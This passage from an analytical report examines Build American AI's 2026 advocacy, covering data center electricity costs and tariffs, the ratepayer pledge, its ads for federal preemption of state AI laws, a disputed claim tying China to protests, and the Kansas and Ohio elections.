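Wholesale prices can affect people who live far from any data center. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is high, and the price rises as spare supply shrinks. The bill for 2026–27 was $16 billion, and *Building Data Centers Without Breaking PJM*, by the environmental group NRDC, attributes the increase almost entirely to forecasts of data center growth. Because the auctions use forecasts, customers can start paying for data centers before anyone has built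 them. PJM expected to add 5 to 7 gigawatts of data centers a year from 2027 to 2032 but only 2 to 3 gigawatts of new supply.

None of this means that data centers raise bills everywhere. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consultancy E3, argues that rates have risen for several reasons and points out that large increases have occurred where electricity use fell. It cites similar findings from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with PJM as the exception, and a Georgia Tech paper that found only a small average increase in a subset of counties after their first data center.

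The economists who used fiber-optic cables to study jobs also found higher local electricity prices, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Data centers are good* (2026). If the industry cites that research on jobs, it should also mention the higher prices.

The evidence that data centers raise power bills is strongest in PJM, the regional grid that includes Ohio but not Kansas or Wisconsin. Ohioans who blamed data centers for higher bills therefore had better evidence than people in the other two states.

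### An example with made-up numbers

Suppose a utility's plants and lines cost $500 million a year and it sells 5 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. It charges 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $1,000. Then a new data center needs 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and the new plants and lines to serve it cost another $400 million a year.

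The utility has to recover $900 million from sales of 7.5 billion kilowatt-hours, so if everybody pays the same rate, the price rises to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. The household now pays $1,200. The data center pays its full electricity bill of $300 million, but that is $100 million less than it costs to serve, and the other customers pay the difference. Somebody can therefore say that data centers pay for their own energy, and be correct about the bill, even though households subsidize them.

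A large-load tariff is a separate set of terms for very big customers. In this example, the data center would pay the full $400 million under such a tariff, and the household's bill would stay at $1,000.

A good tariff also has to account for data centers that never open or use much less power than they requested. Duke University warns of "stranded assets", expensive equipment for customers who never arrive. In Kansas, large customers must pay for at least 80% of the demand they contracted for, put up collateral worth about two years of minimum bills, and cover the upgrades they need, according to the Kansas Department of Commerce (2026). The table applies an 80% minimum to the imaginary utility and treats all of its costs as fixed.

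| Illustrative case | Data center pays per year | Household pays per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | – | $1,000 |
| Same rate for everyone | $300 million | $1,200 |
| Large-load tariff covering the full cost | $400 million | $1,000 |
| Data center never opens, no minimum payment | $0 | $1,800 |
| Data center never opens, 80% minimum payment | $320 million | $1,160 |
| Serving it costs only $150 million, same rate for everyone | $217 million | $867 |

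The last row is the industry's best case. If the utility has spare capacity and needs to build little, a big new customer helps pay for the existing plants and lines, and everyone's bill falls. This is one reason studies of different regions can have different results and all be correct.

A tariff can't do much about wholesale prices. If data centers across the region raise the utility's cost of buying power for its existing customers by half a cent per kilowatt-hour, the household pays $50 more a year, even when the local data center pays for all of its own plants and lines. Only more supply or less demand would lower that part of the bill.

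### The industry's promise to pay

In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the industry's main answer to these complaints, companies agreed in March to do five things:

- Build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centers and pay its full cost.
- Pay for all the grid upgrades that their data centers require.
- Negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power and equipment whether they use the electricity or not.
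- Hire locally and help train workers.
- Make backup generators available to the grid during shortages, when possible.

On paper, this is a good answer to the problems above. New supply would help with wholesale prices and the cost of power plants, the second commitment deals with the costs Jacobs found, and the third protects households if a data center never opens. If companies did all of it, most of the case that data centers raise household bills would disappear.

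But the pledge doesn't force them to. Ruddock (2026), in *Trump and Big Tech's PR Campaign for Data Centers is Too Little*, called it nonbinding and unenforceable. By late July, 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities, had signed. By then, Trump was promising that bills would fall because data centers would have power left over for the grid. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the companies' own generation would offset rising demand.

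The Data Center Coalition, a trade association separate from Build American AI, went further than the pledge, running ads that said data centers across the nation "are paying their own energy costs". Jacobs told Moore that the claim was easy to make, but that in most cases brought to regulators, data centers were not covering the cost of building new power plants. He added that some transmission agreements clearly push costs onto all customers.

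Jacobs has the stronger argument about the past. His $4.3 billion figure shows how much utilities and regulators would have to change for the pledge to work, but it can't show that companies broke the pledge, because it covers 2024, more than a year before they made it. A tariff or a law could make the pledge enforceable. On 19 November, after the election, the Senate passed a bill that would make data centers pay for their energy and for upgrades to the wider transmission network, and sent it to the House (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*).

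The UCS objection mostly doesn't contradict Build American AI's own position. The group asked states to make companies pay for what they consume, which suggests that companies don't already do so everywhere.

### What the group wanted, and why it chose Colorado, Georgia and Texas

Besides asking companies to cover their own costs, Build American AI promised to support leaders whose policies made data centers benefit communities first, according to Axios. This position wasn't extreme, since Third Way, a center-left think tank, had published a similar argument three weeks earlier. *No Free Ride* (Schmidt, 2026) also said that communities shouldn't have to choose between refusing growth and accepting it at any cost.

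"Costs" could mean just a grid connection, or it could also include higher wholesale prices and lost sales tax. "Benefit" could mean tax revenue, permanent jobs or a check from the developer. Some companies were already offering the check. In August, Meta announced a $1 billion fund for communities that host its data centers, according to Semafor's *US tech leaders stage data center charm offensive* (2026). Amazon committed $1 billion in October. According to Scripps News' *Amazon to invest $1B into data center communities amid backlash against rollouts* (2026), Amazon had already spent more than that in such communities over the previous three years, so the new money may be less of a change than it sounds.

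The three model states don't clear this up. The group praised Texas for making companies pay, but its reasons for choosing Colorado and Georgia are less clear. Party balance was probably one reason, since the group wanted support from both parties and Colorado's governor was a Democrat, while those of Texas and Georgia were Republicans. But the three have little in common as policy examples. Colorado's governor was enthusiastic, but that doesn't establish who pays. Georgia's costly tax exemption is hard to reconcile with companies covering their own costs, unless those costs exclude taxes.

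Texas is the strangest choice because of Governor Abbott's pause on new grid approvals. A data center can't open without a grid connection or its own power supply, so for many new projects the pause would work much like a moratorium while it lasted.

The group may have seen an important difference between a state that stops approvals to work out who should pay, which can start again once it has an answer, and a state that stops because residents don't want data centers, which may never start again. There was also a practical reason to stay on good terms with Abbott. The enormous Stargate campus that Oracle is to operate for OpenAI is in Abilene, Texas, and in early August OpenAI had published an open letter to Abbott promising to be a partner in "responsible AI infrastructure development". With Brockman among the network's main donors, criticizing Abbott would have been awkward, and it was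 easy to praise the part of the policy that companies had already promised to follow.

Still, the choice weakened any argument that a state should never delay construction. Kansans who wanted the state to stop approving data centers until it had worked out who would pay for them could have cited one of the group's own models.

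## What the ads said about AI, China and who should regulate it

Before it took up data centers, Build American AI campaigned mainly for a single national AI law that would override state AI laws. The group was still running ads for this in August 2026, the month it announced the data center campaign.

### The first campaign

When the group launched in October 2025, organizers told Axios that it would promote federal rather than state regulation of AI. It also appeared ready to target politicians who wanted their states to regulate AI. A $10 million campaign followed on 24 November. According to CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025), the plan was to run television, digital and social media ads and organize 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in the first week.

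President Trump already agreed with the group. Six days earlier he had written that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", and on the same day Leamer posted a photograph of himself at the White House, where he was discussing a national framework. The campaign targeted Congress, where Republicans hoped to attach preemption to a must-pass bill.

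### One request, several audiences

The 2026 online ads gave different people different reasons to support the same policy. One warned that when AI rules vary between states, "innovation grinds to a halt". Others showed flags and said that "America must lead the AI race", or asked viewers to support Trump's call for a national standard. The ads about "a more inclusive economy" attacked Wall Street elitism instead. Ecarma took this as an attempt to appeal to both conservatives and liberals. That seems right, but it is an inference from the ads' words and pictures, because Meta's ad library does not show which party an ad's viewers support.

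The letter to Congress that many of these ads promoted asked for "a unified approach to how this technology is adopted". One ad said that "Congress must act now", which sounds like a call for regulation, but a template on the group's website asked legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Transformer found that neither the group nor its affiliates had ever said in any detail what the national standard should contain. People who wanted tough federal rules could therefore sign up for the campaign alongside people who wanted none, and the group could count them all as supporters.

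### Half a million supporters at about a dollar each

In February 2026 Build American AI said it had more than 500,000 grassroots supporters. Most had apparently signed up through its ads, which asked people to help "beat China" and keep AI jobs in the country. Transformer estimated from Google and Meta data that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on those ads by early March.

If all the names came from those ads, each cost $1.00 to $1.20. The ads had 10 to 12 million views, so about one in every 20 to 24 views would have produced a supporter. That is a high rate for online advertising, and some of the names may have come from elsewhere.

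Supporter lists like this are useful in Washington even if most people on them do nothing more. Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026) traced the tactic to the cryptocurrency industry. The crypto exchange Coinbase had created a nonprofit, Stand With Crypto, that graded candidates and organized supporters to call Congress, and politicians found a "crypto voter" harder to dismiss than a few rich executives. Transformer noted that Chris Lehane, now OpenAI's head of global affairs, often gets credit for that strategy. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival group Public First Action, called Build American AI's list "vaporware". The people on it seem to be real, but submitting an email address is weak evidence that they care about preemption.

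Model Republic's investigation *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 accounts on X that a marketing firm had probably paid to share articles, most of them favorable to the AI industry. One post disclosed that it was an ad and named Build American AI. Most of the others disclosed nothing, and because the firm had many clients, they may not all have been for Build American AI.

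### The argument for preemption

The ads were too short to make much of an argument, but in January 2026 Leamer and the leaders of more than 40 other organizations signed a letter to Congress that gave a fuller version. In the letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), they asked for a temporary override of certain state AI laws. The letter's argument has three main premises.

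The first is that state laws differ. The letter pointed to hundreds of state AI bills and complained of a growing patchwork, but most bills never become law. The letter also said that a few states risked setting the standard for the whole country. These two complaints conflict, because if companies follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, they have only one set of rules to deal with. The remaining complaint is that people in Kansas can't vote for California's legislators. That is a fair objection about democracy, but a strict federal law would answer it just as well as a lenient one.

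The second premise is that complying with many laws is expensive, so prices rise and startups suffer more than large firms, which can afford lawyers. This is plausible for broad rules covering every business that uses AI, but much less so for New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety requirements for the largest AI companies. The letter included no cost estimate. Legislators who worry about startups can also exempt them without overriding the whole law.

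The third premise is that delay helps China. In June 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* warned that without action by Congress, America was "at serious risk of ceding its dominance" in AI. This supports preemption only if state laws slow American companies enough to affect the race. A ban on a type of model or a months-long wait for approval might do that, but a duty to publish a safety plan probably wouldn't. The ads didn't distinguish between these kinds of law.

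Even if all three premises are true, they support passing a national law, and stopping the states from regulating AI before Congress has passed one needs a further argument. Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act whose congressional campaign was opposed by Leading the Future, told CNBC that there should eventually be a federal standard, but asked why states should have to stop making progress before Washington had solved the problem. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections* similarly called for Congress to pass enforceable rules without pressing states to weaken theirs.

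The letter responded that a pause would be temporary, that existing laws would still apply and that Congress would have time to write something better. But a pause also gives companies much of what they want, so they have less reason to help pass the law that is supposed to follow. An expiry date reduces this problem, especially if the pause is short.

Leading the Future's position was less clear than the ads suggested. In July 2026, Vlasto told CNBC that the super PAC did not oppose state laws and cited its support for the RAISE Act, though the group had spent about $8 million opposing Bores.

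The preemption ads are also in some tension with the data center campaign. Build American AI told Congress that states should not each write their own AI rules, then recommended three states with different data center policies as models for the rest. The best defense of holding both positions is that a data center sits in one place, while an AI model is available everywhere. But that distinction also means preemption would do little for data centers. The projects in trouble were mostly held up by zoning votes, permits and local moratoriums, and a law overriding state rules on AI models would not affect those.

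### What happened in Washington

Congress came close to preempting state AI laws before Build American AI existed. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a 10-year ban on enforcing those laws. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the ban. The Senate's version tied it to federal money, but senators voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations* attributed the failure to a backlash in both parties, and noted that some Republicans supported state laws protecting children from AI.

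The attempt that coincided with the group's November ads failed too. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead, and Moore reported that Build American AI applauded it. The order set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their federal funding. A president can't repeal state laws by order, so it also directed officials to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt them. The bill was not supposed to preempt state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

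By 2026, proposals in Congress offered more regulation in exchange for overriding state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer advocates objected, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would override state laws but also legally require AI companies to take care to prevent harm and let the government block unsafe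 models.

Neither draft had become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork to survive the midterms but thought the results could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. A national standard with tougher oversight might fit the wording of the group's ads without being the light regulation its allies wanted.

### The $23.6 billion claim

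Build American AI also partly blamed China for opposition to data centers. In a post on its social media account, the group wrote that "China-aligned networks helped fuel the campaigns" that had stalled $23.6 billion of AI infrastructure in 14 states. There is no evidence that the post ran as a paid ad.

The number comes from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that mainly advocates for the crypto industry. Its June 2026 report, *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, covers 21 local campaigns involving the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small far-left party. The report shows that the total is the full announced value of five projects.

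| Project | Value | What happened | The party's role, according to the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeForest, Wisconsin | $12 billion | The village called it "not feasible" and the developer withdrew | Supported residents, who had their own group |
| Prince George's County, Maryland | $5 billion | The county paused permits, then passed a two-year moratorium | Coached residents and ran a petition with over 20,000 signatures |
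| Tucson, Arizona | $3.6 billion | The city refused to annex the site, Amazon withdrew and the project moved outside the city | Worked with a local coalition and another socialist group |
| Chandler, Arizona | $2 billion | The city council rejected it 7–0 | Brought residents to city hall |
| Franklin Township, Indiana | $1 billion | Google withdrew before a vote it was going to lose | Amplified a campaign that a residents' group led |

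The five projects are in four states. The 14 states in the post are those where the institute found any PSL campaign, including two campaigns that failed and five still under way. The institute's summary conflates the two numbers, so the group probably copied the mistake. The DeForest project accounts for more than half of the money. Of the three states where the data center campaign began, Wisconsin had four of the 21 PSL campaigns, Ohio had one and Kansas had none.

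The link to China is weaker than the link between the party and the protests. It runs through Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai who has funded left-wing organizations. The institute reported that entities Singham controlled sent $278 million to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023, but the party isn't one of them. Berkemeyer, in *‘No Kings’ Network Exposed As Major Force Behind Data Center, Flock Opposition*, described the party as associated with Singham and reported that federal prosecutors had opened a grand jury investigation into the network's finances. Singham and the organizations deny taking direction from the Chinese government, and nobody has charged them with wrongdoing. Berkemeyer's article covers a second report that also gives the $23.6 billion figure, but both figures appear to come from the same count, not separate ones.

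Even if the party deserved all the credit for all five projects, they would be a small part of the opposition. A risk analyst told Fortune (2026) that local opposition had blocked or stalled at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025. Fortune (2026) also reported that the research firm Data Center Watch had counted at least 75 projects, worth over $130 billion, that were delayed or canceled in the first three months of 2026. The five projects come to about 8% of the combined value, or somewhat more if some projects are in both counts. The number of active opposition groups had also more than doubled since the end of 2025, from 396 to 833.

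OpenAI banned a group of probably Chinese accounts that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centers, but it saw no sign that they had succeeded. Ben Nimmo, who leads the company's threat investigations, said that "the debate existed already". OpenAI had reason to want the opposite finding, which makes this one more convincing. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, hadn't found much either, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). Linvill couldn't rule out secret payments, but he thought China had no need to make them because the people complaining about data centers were real and sincere.

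The post's claim is partly true, because a party with ties to Singham's network helped organize some successful protests. But it is misleading as an explanation of why Americans opposed data centers. In Gallup's March poll, 71% of Americans opposed having one in their area, whereas the party got only 167,772 votes in the 2024 presidential election.

### What the ads left out

None of the ads on record mention the risks that state AI laws are meant to reduce. Readers were told that differing rules bring innovation to a halt, but not that one of those rules requires the largest AI companies to have safety protocols. The ads asked people to support replacing state laws, and that request is hard to judge without knowing what the laws do. Advertisers don't usually make the other side's case, though, and a Facebook ad has little room for it.

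The group addressed job losses only to reassure people. According to Ecarma, its message was that AI would empower workers rather than replace them. The ads promised to keep AI jobs in America, which is a separate question from whether AI will eliminate other jobs there.

No documented ad aimed specifically at Kansas, Ohio or Wisconsin mentioned AI regulation. The campaign message that the group gave Axios did not include who should regulate AI. People in the three states may well still have seen the August ad about state rules, because the group was advertising on Facebook at the time.

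## Kansas: a governor's race, a Senate race and a proposed moratorium

The data center fight in Kansas was largely about Senate Bill 98, which gives developers of large data centers a 20-year exemption from state and local sales tax. Both nominees for governor, Ty Masterson, the Republican president of the state Senate, and Cindy Holscher, a Democratic senator from the Kansas City suburbs, voted for it in April 2025. By the fall of 2026 Masterson was defending the law and Holscher wanted to halt new data centers. Holscher won by about 7,000 votes.

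### The tax break and the projects

To qualify for the exemption, a company must invest at least $250 million over five years, create 20 jobs within two years, buy electricity from local utilities for 10 years and commit to conserving cooling water, according to Salina Post's *Debate about Kansas law incentivizing data center construction charges up governor's race* (2026). It then pays no sales tax on construction, equipment or maintenance. The state's rate is 6.5% before local taxes, so the exemption would be worth about $16 million on $250 million of taxable purchases, or roughly $800,000 for each job the law requires. The bill's supporters assumed that no data center would come to a state without such an exemption. The House passed the bill 85–37, the Senate passed it 26–8, and Democratic Gov. Laura Kelly signed it.

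Developers then proposed at least a dozen data centers. Paul Hughes, a state official who works on very large projects, attributed the surge partly to the new law and to better transmission lines and broadband. In *Data Centers in Kansas*, he also listed "speculative development" as a reason, so some of the proposed centers may never be built.

The proposals varied a good deal. In Kansas City, Kansas, one developer wanted to build a $12.6 billion campus without disclosing who would occupy it, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Kansas City, Kansas, planning commission advances proposed $12.6B data center*. In Finney County, in the state's southwest, Triple Oak Power of Portland, Oregon, chose land where a family grows triticale, sorghum and hay, as KCUR (2026) reported. Barber County approved a project linked to Google in August 2026. In Spring Hill the proposal collapsed after residents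 objected, according to Smith (2026), in *Will the data center backlash reshape our oolitics?*

People in several towns petitioned against data centers. Kansas law lets city residents petition for an ordinance, which the council must then adopt or put to a vote. The law excludes administrative decisions, so whether a given petition qualifies can be disputed. Three cities, Edgerton, El Dorado and Emporia, went to court over petitions, according to States Newsroom's *Kansans fear impacts of data centers despite promise of economic benefits* (2026). No results were found for any local ballot measure on data centers in Kansas in November. Across the state line, voters in Independence, Missouri, recalled a councilman who had supported tax incentives for a data center. *United in Opposition* (LeBeau, 2026) reported that nearly 70% favored the recall in unofficial results.

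A bipartisan group of state legislators opposed the largest data centers, according to States Newsroom's *Kansas Democrats face political consequences for embracing public uprising against data centers* (2026). The day before the election, *In Kansas, a data center backlash is uniting voters* (Gardenswartz, 2026) reported that some Trump supporters were turning against the president over health, utility costs and farmland.

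### Would data centers pay their own way?

Kansas is outside PJM, the regional grid with the strongest evidence that data centers raise bills. Kansans worried mostly about what the proposed projects would do, and the state had fairly good protection on paper.

State regulators approved a large-load tariff for Evergy, the state's largest electric utility, in November 2025. The Kansas Department of Commerce lists minimum payments, collateral and upgrade charges among the state's protections. Senate Bill 98 also bars data centers from a 40% electricity discount that Kansas typically offers companies making huge investments.

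These terms largely fulfill Build American AI's promise that companies should pay for what they consume. They are less conclusive about the cost of new power plants, which regulators still have to divide among customers. Masterson's platform called for a law requiring the Kansas Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities, to confirm in every rate case that data centers were paying the full cost of their electricity. That proposal suggests the existing rules did not already guarantee this.

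A tariff also protects only the customers of the utility that has it. The Finney County site is near a coal-fired plant owned by another utility, Sunflower Electric, so Evergy's terms would not protect Sunflower's customers. Electricity tariffs don't make up for 20 years of lost sales tax either.

### The primaries, and $800,000 for Masterson

According to Moore, utility bills and a possible moratorium came up in both parties' primaries for governor. The Democratic side is better documented. Holscher said data centers kept coming up at the 80 or so town halls she held across the state, and she called for a statewide moratorium. On 4 August she beat Ethan Corson, whom Governor Kelly had endorsed, by 10 points.

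The Kansas Press Association opinion column *The AI data center push has roiled Kansas politics* (2026) credited the moratorium with part of that win. This is plausible, but the 10-point margin doesn't measure support for a moratorium, because the candidates also differed in other ways. Corson had campaigned mainly as the Democrat who could win in November, and Holscher had also broken with Kelly over public money to bring the Kansas City Chiefs football team to the state.

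The clearest attack on the Republican side came from Kansas Comeback, a political action committee linked to rival candidate Philip Sarnecki. It criticized Masterson's vote for the tax break in Senate Bill 98, according to a Kansas Reflector story quoted in Tony's Kansas City's *Data Centers Might Destroy Ty Masterson?!?* (2026). Sunflower State Journal's *Sarnecki-affiliated PAC launches assault against Masterson* (2026) reported that the committee had booked or spent about $360,000 on broadcast television, beginning in the Wichita market. During the primary, Masterson issued a "Kansas Ratepayer Protection Pledge", promising to make data centers pay for their power, protect the state's water and oppose using eminent domain to take land for them.

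The super PAC Leading the Future spent $800,000 supporting Masterson, who won the nomination with Trump's endorsement. That was more than twice the reported spending on television ads by Kansas Comeback, a rival committee that may have spent more later. Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, described Leading the Future as "dabbling" in governors' races and gave Kansas and Florida as the examples.

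The super PAC's reasons for choosing Masterson may have had little to do with data centers. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Jenkins that AI policy belonged at the federal level, which is the network's older cause. Researchers who had collected more than 175 ads from AI-funded super PACs said most did not discuss AI, so a viewer could easily have seen a pro-Masterson ad paid for by Leading the Future without learning about AI or data centers.

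The super PAC spent the $800,000 on a candidate before a primary on 4 August. That spending was separate from Build American AI's data center campaign, an issue campaign that the nonprofit announced on 31 August.

### What Build American AI ran in Kansas

Judging by Ecarma's account, Build American AI was advertising in Kansas by early September. No detailed record of the Kansas ads has surfaced, so the stations and websites that carried them, their dates, their cost and their audience are unknown.

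The public files of television stations in Wichita, Topeka and Kansas City could show which ads ran there. The Kansas City market crosses the state line, so some of its stations are in Missouri, and ads on them would have reached Missourians too. Meta's ad library could show whether a Facebook ad was aimed mostly at Kansans or was a national ad that some Kansans saw.

*National political action committees pour money into Kansas data center politics* (O'Shea Becker, 28 October 2026) reported that committees favoring data centers were sending money and messages into the state. That description fits Leading the Future better than Build American AI, which is a nonprofit, not a political action committee. There is no reliable total for what such committees spent on Masterson after the primary. In October Holscher criticized the technology industry for spending about $1 million on Masterson's campaign,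 a figure that probably includes Leading the Future's $800,000.

### An issue campaign that matched one candidate

Axios reported that the group said it was focusing on issues, not specific races. In Kansas the two were hard to separate, because one nominee's position was very close to the group's and the other nominee wanted what the group opposed.

| | Build American AI | Masterson | Holscher |
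|---|---|---|---|
| New data centers | Keep building | Build where local officials agree | Pause until the state has stronger rules |
| Electricity | Companies should pay for what they consume | Companies should pay the full cost, with regulators checking | Revisit the rules so that other customers' bills don't surge |
| Taxes | Data centers bring local revenue | They could bring cities property-tax relief | Voted for the sales-tax exemption, then sought stronger financial limits |

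*'Doesn't matter if you're red or blue'* (Schoenig, 2026) reported that Masterson opposed moratoriums and that his version of community choice was "Let the locals decide". Like the network, he argued that America would either win the AI race or hand it to China. These similarities are not evidence that he and the group planned their messages together. He made his pledge weeks before the group launched, and the pledge's name closely follows the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which is a likelier source for both his message and the group's.

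The super PAC's spending and the nonprofit's ads could still have reinforced each other. Leading the Future helped Masterson in the primary. If Build American AI then persuaded some Kansans that data centers could pay their own way, they would have seen a moratorium as less necessary and Masterson's position as more sensible, without the ads naming him. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto had spoken for both organizations. Outside groups are generally free to plan with each other, because the usual restrictions apply to planning with a candidate.

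But the spending could just as easily have hurt Masterson. Holscher used the industry's money as an argument against him, calling it "corrupt, pay-to-play politics". Ads defending data centers would also have kept voters thinking about an issue on which her position was more popular than his. It is impossible to tell which effect was larger without knowing who saw the ads.

Holscher was also vulnerable on this issue because she had voted for the tax break. Masterson called her a flip-flopper. KSHB 41's *Masterson, Holscher diverge on data centers as Kansas governor's race heats up* (2026) quotes one resident who didn't think calling for a moratorium after voting for Senate Bill 98 was enough to earn a vote. Another resident, Rebecca Davis, who opposed a project in Tonganoxie, said data centers were the election's defining issue for her.

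### The governor's race

The Associated Press (AP) called the race for Holscher on 12 November, nine days after the election. She then led 50.3% to 49.7%, according to Inquisitr's *Cindy Holscher defeats Ty Masterson for Kansas governor, AP projects* (2026). It was the closest Kansas governor's race since 1974.

Holscher had made the moratorium a cornerstone of her campaign, and with a margin this small it may well have made the difference, but many other factors could have too. The AP report in Salina Post's *Read Ty Masterson's statement after loss in race for Kansas governor* (2026) describes a national wave of Democratic victories, and Democrats also unseated the state's Republican attorney general, Kris Kobach. Holscher won even though the Republican Governors Association spent $19 million on advertising, much of it portraying her as an extreme liberal, and Kansas had never elected two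 Democratic governors in a row. Leading the Future's $800,000 was small next to that $19 million, though it probably had more effect in a primary than it would have had in the fall.

### The Senate race

Adam Hamilton, a Methodist pastor, beat the Republican incumbent, Roger Marshall, to become the first Democrat to win a Senate race in Kansas since 1932. *Hamilton wins* (Hills, 2026) described Marshall as a fierce Trump loyalist. With 93% of votes counted, Hamilton led 53% to 44.8% (Skinner, 2026, *Adam Hamilton beats Roger Marshall, ending Kansas Democrats' drought*). The final polls had been much closer, and one in mid-October put Marshall a point ahead.

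Data centers are a less visible issue in this race. Neither candidate's position on them is clear from the available record, although an outside group called Tomorrow Together advertised against Marshall. He was one of the 99 senators who voted in July 2025 to remove the ban on enforcing state AI laws, but that vote is weak evidence of his position on data centers. Money came into the race for other reasons, too. At the start of October, a Republican super PAC was moving millions of dollars from North Carolina to Kansas as the party tried to save a seat it had expected to hold, according to *Millions in political ads flooding Kansas as Hamilton and Marshall battle* (Keegan, 2026).

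Hamilton's result is a reason for caution about treating Holscher's win as a sign that the moratorium won votes. In the partial count, Hamilton won by about eight points and Holscher by less than one on the same ballot. If the moratorium had strongly attracted voters, Holscher might have been expected to do at least as well as Hamilton. The comparison is rough, because they faced different opponents and Hamilton, unlike Holscher, had raised far more money than his opponent.

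### What happens to the moratorium

Kansas may not get a moratorium despite Holscher's victory. Republicans kept control of both chambers of the legislature, and a bill to pause construction would have to get through a Senate still led by Masterson, whom she defeated. New York's governor imposed a moratorium without a new law, but it is unclear whether a Kansas governor could do the same. Build American AI had said from the start that its campaign would expand as legislatures prepared bills for 2027, and that year's session in Kansas may matter more to the group than the election did.

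## Ohio: the Senate race between Jon Husted and Sherrod Brown

Build American AI spent about half of its television money in Ohio, where data centers had become a central issue in a race that could decide control of the US Senate. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who had lost his Senate seat in 2024, blamed the data centers on Jon Husted, his Republican opponent. Governor Mike DeWine had appointed Husted in January 2025 to replace JD Vance in the Senate. Brown won by about five points. On the same day, at least 14 Ohio communities voted for bans or other restrictions on data centers.

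### What Build American AI ran in Ohio

The best record of the campaign is in television stations' public files. *Revealed*, an investigation by Donnelly and Takver (2026) for the climate news site DeSmog, found that Build American AI had bought at least $2.54 million of ads on at least 16 Ohio stations. The ads ran between Labor Day, 7 September, and 21 October. With that many stations, they presumably reached several of the state's television markets, but the files don't show how many people saw them. At least one ad also appears in Google's archive of online advertising.

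The same files show that the campaign's orders up to 24 October came to $1.5 million in Wisconsin and $1.1 million in Kansas. Jesse Hunt, who has spoken for both Leading the Future and Build American AI, confirmed that the nonprofit was spending over $5 million in the three states, but did not confirm the amount for each. The total is about a tenth of the $50 million the nonprofit had in the bank, and it excludes ads by Connected Ohio, which belongs to the data center trade association.

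In its filings, the group called the ads "non-candidate issue ads", and they endorsed neither Husted nor Brown. Their last recorded date was 13 days before the election, when a group trying to elect somebody would normally be spending heavily. That timing supports the group's description, although airtime is also most expensive then, and the files may be incomplete.

In one ad, the group said that where some people picture computers and servers, it sees "electricians, engineers, manufacturers". It claimed that data centers had brought Ohio more than $40 billion in investment and over 95,000 jobs. It also said that "politicians or special interests" would not build the future, though many Ohioans would have considered the group itself a special interest.

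Companies plan to invest up to $40 billion in AI infrastructure in Ohio by 2030, according to state data cited in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026). If the ad used this figure, it presented planned investment as investment already made. The ad may have had another source, since Ohio has been attracting data centers for over a decade.

The 95,000 jobs can't all be permanent jobs at data centers. Ohio has a little over 200 data centers, so each would need about 475 workers, three times the national average of 157. The total probably includes jobs in construction, at suppliers and at the shops where these workers spend their wages. Like developers' forecasts, such counts usually measure gross rather than net jobs.

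None of the lines that Donnelly and Takver quoted mention electricity bills, which Brown had been talking about all summer.

### How data centers entered the race

Gearino (2026) recalled in *‘Pitchfork Populism’ Over Data Centers Rattles Ohio’s U.S. Senate Race* that the candidates had paid little attention to data centers a year before the election. Brown and other Democrats were at first reluctant to attack the industry because construction unions, which usually support the party, wanted the work, according to Signal Ohio's *Data centers are animating Ohio politics* (2026).

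That changed in July. Parks (2026), in *Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters*, reported two new Brown ads about data centers on 20 July. According to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), Brown and his supporters called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and accused him of giving corporations over $2.5 billion in tax breaks and making electric bills "spike by thousands of dollars".

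Much of the attack was fair. Husted had championed data centers as lieutenant governor and strongly backed the sales-tax exemption, but he didn't create it. Legislators were already expanding it in 2017, before he took that office. The claim about bills is weaker. Ohio is in PJM, the regional grid where data centers have most clearly pushed up prices, but a typical household there pays roughly $2,000 a year for electricity, so a rise of "thousands" in one year would at least double its bill. The claim could be true only of a few very large users or of several years added together.

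About a decade earlier, Brown had celebrated Amazon's investments in central Ohio, as WYSU's *Ohio’s US Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (2026) pointed out, and Republicans brought this up.

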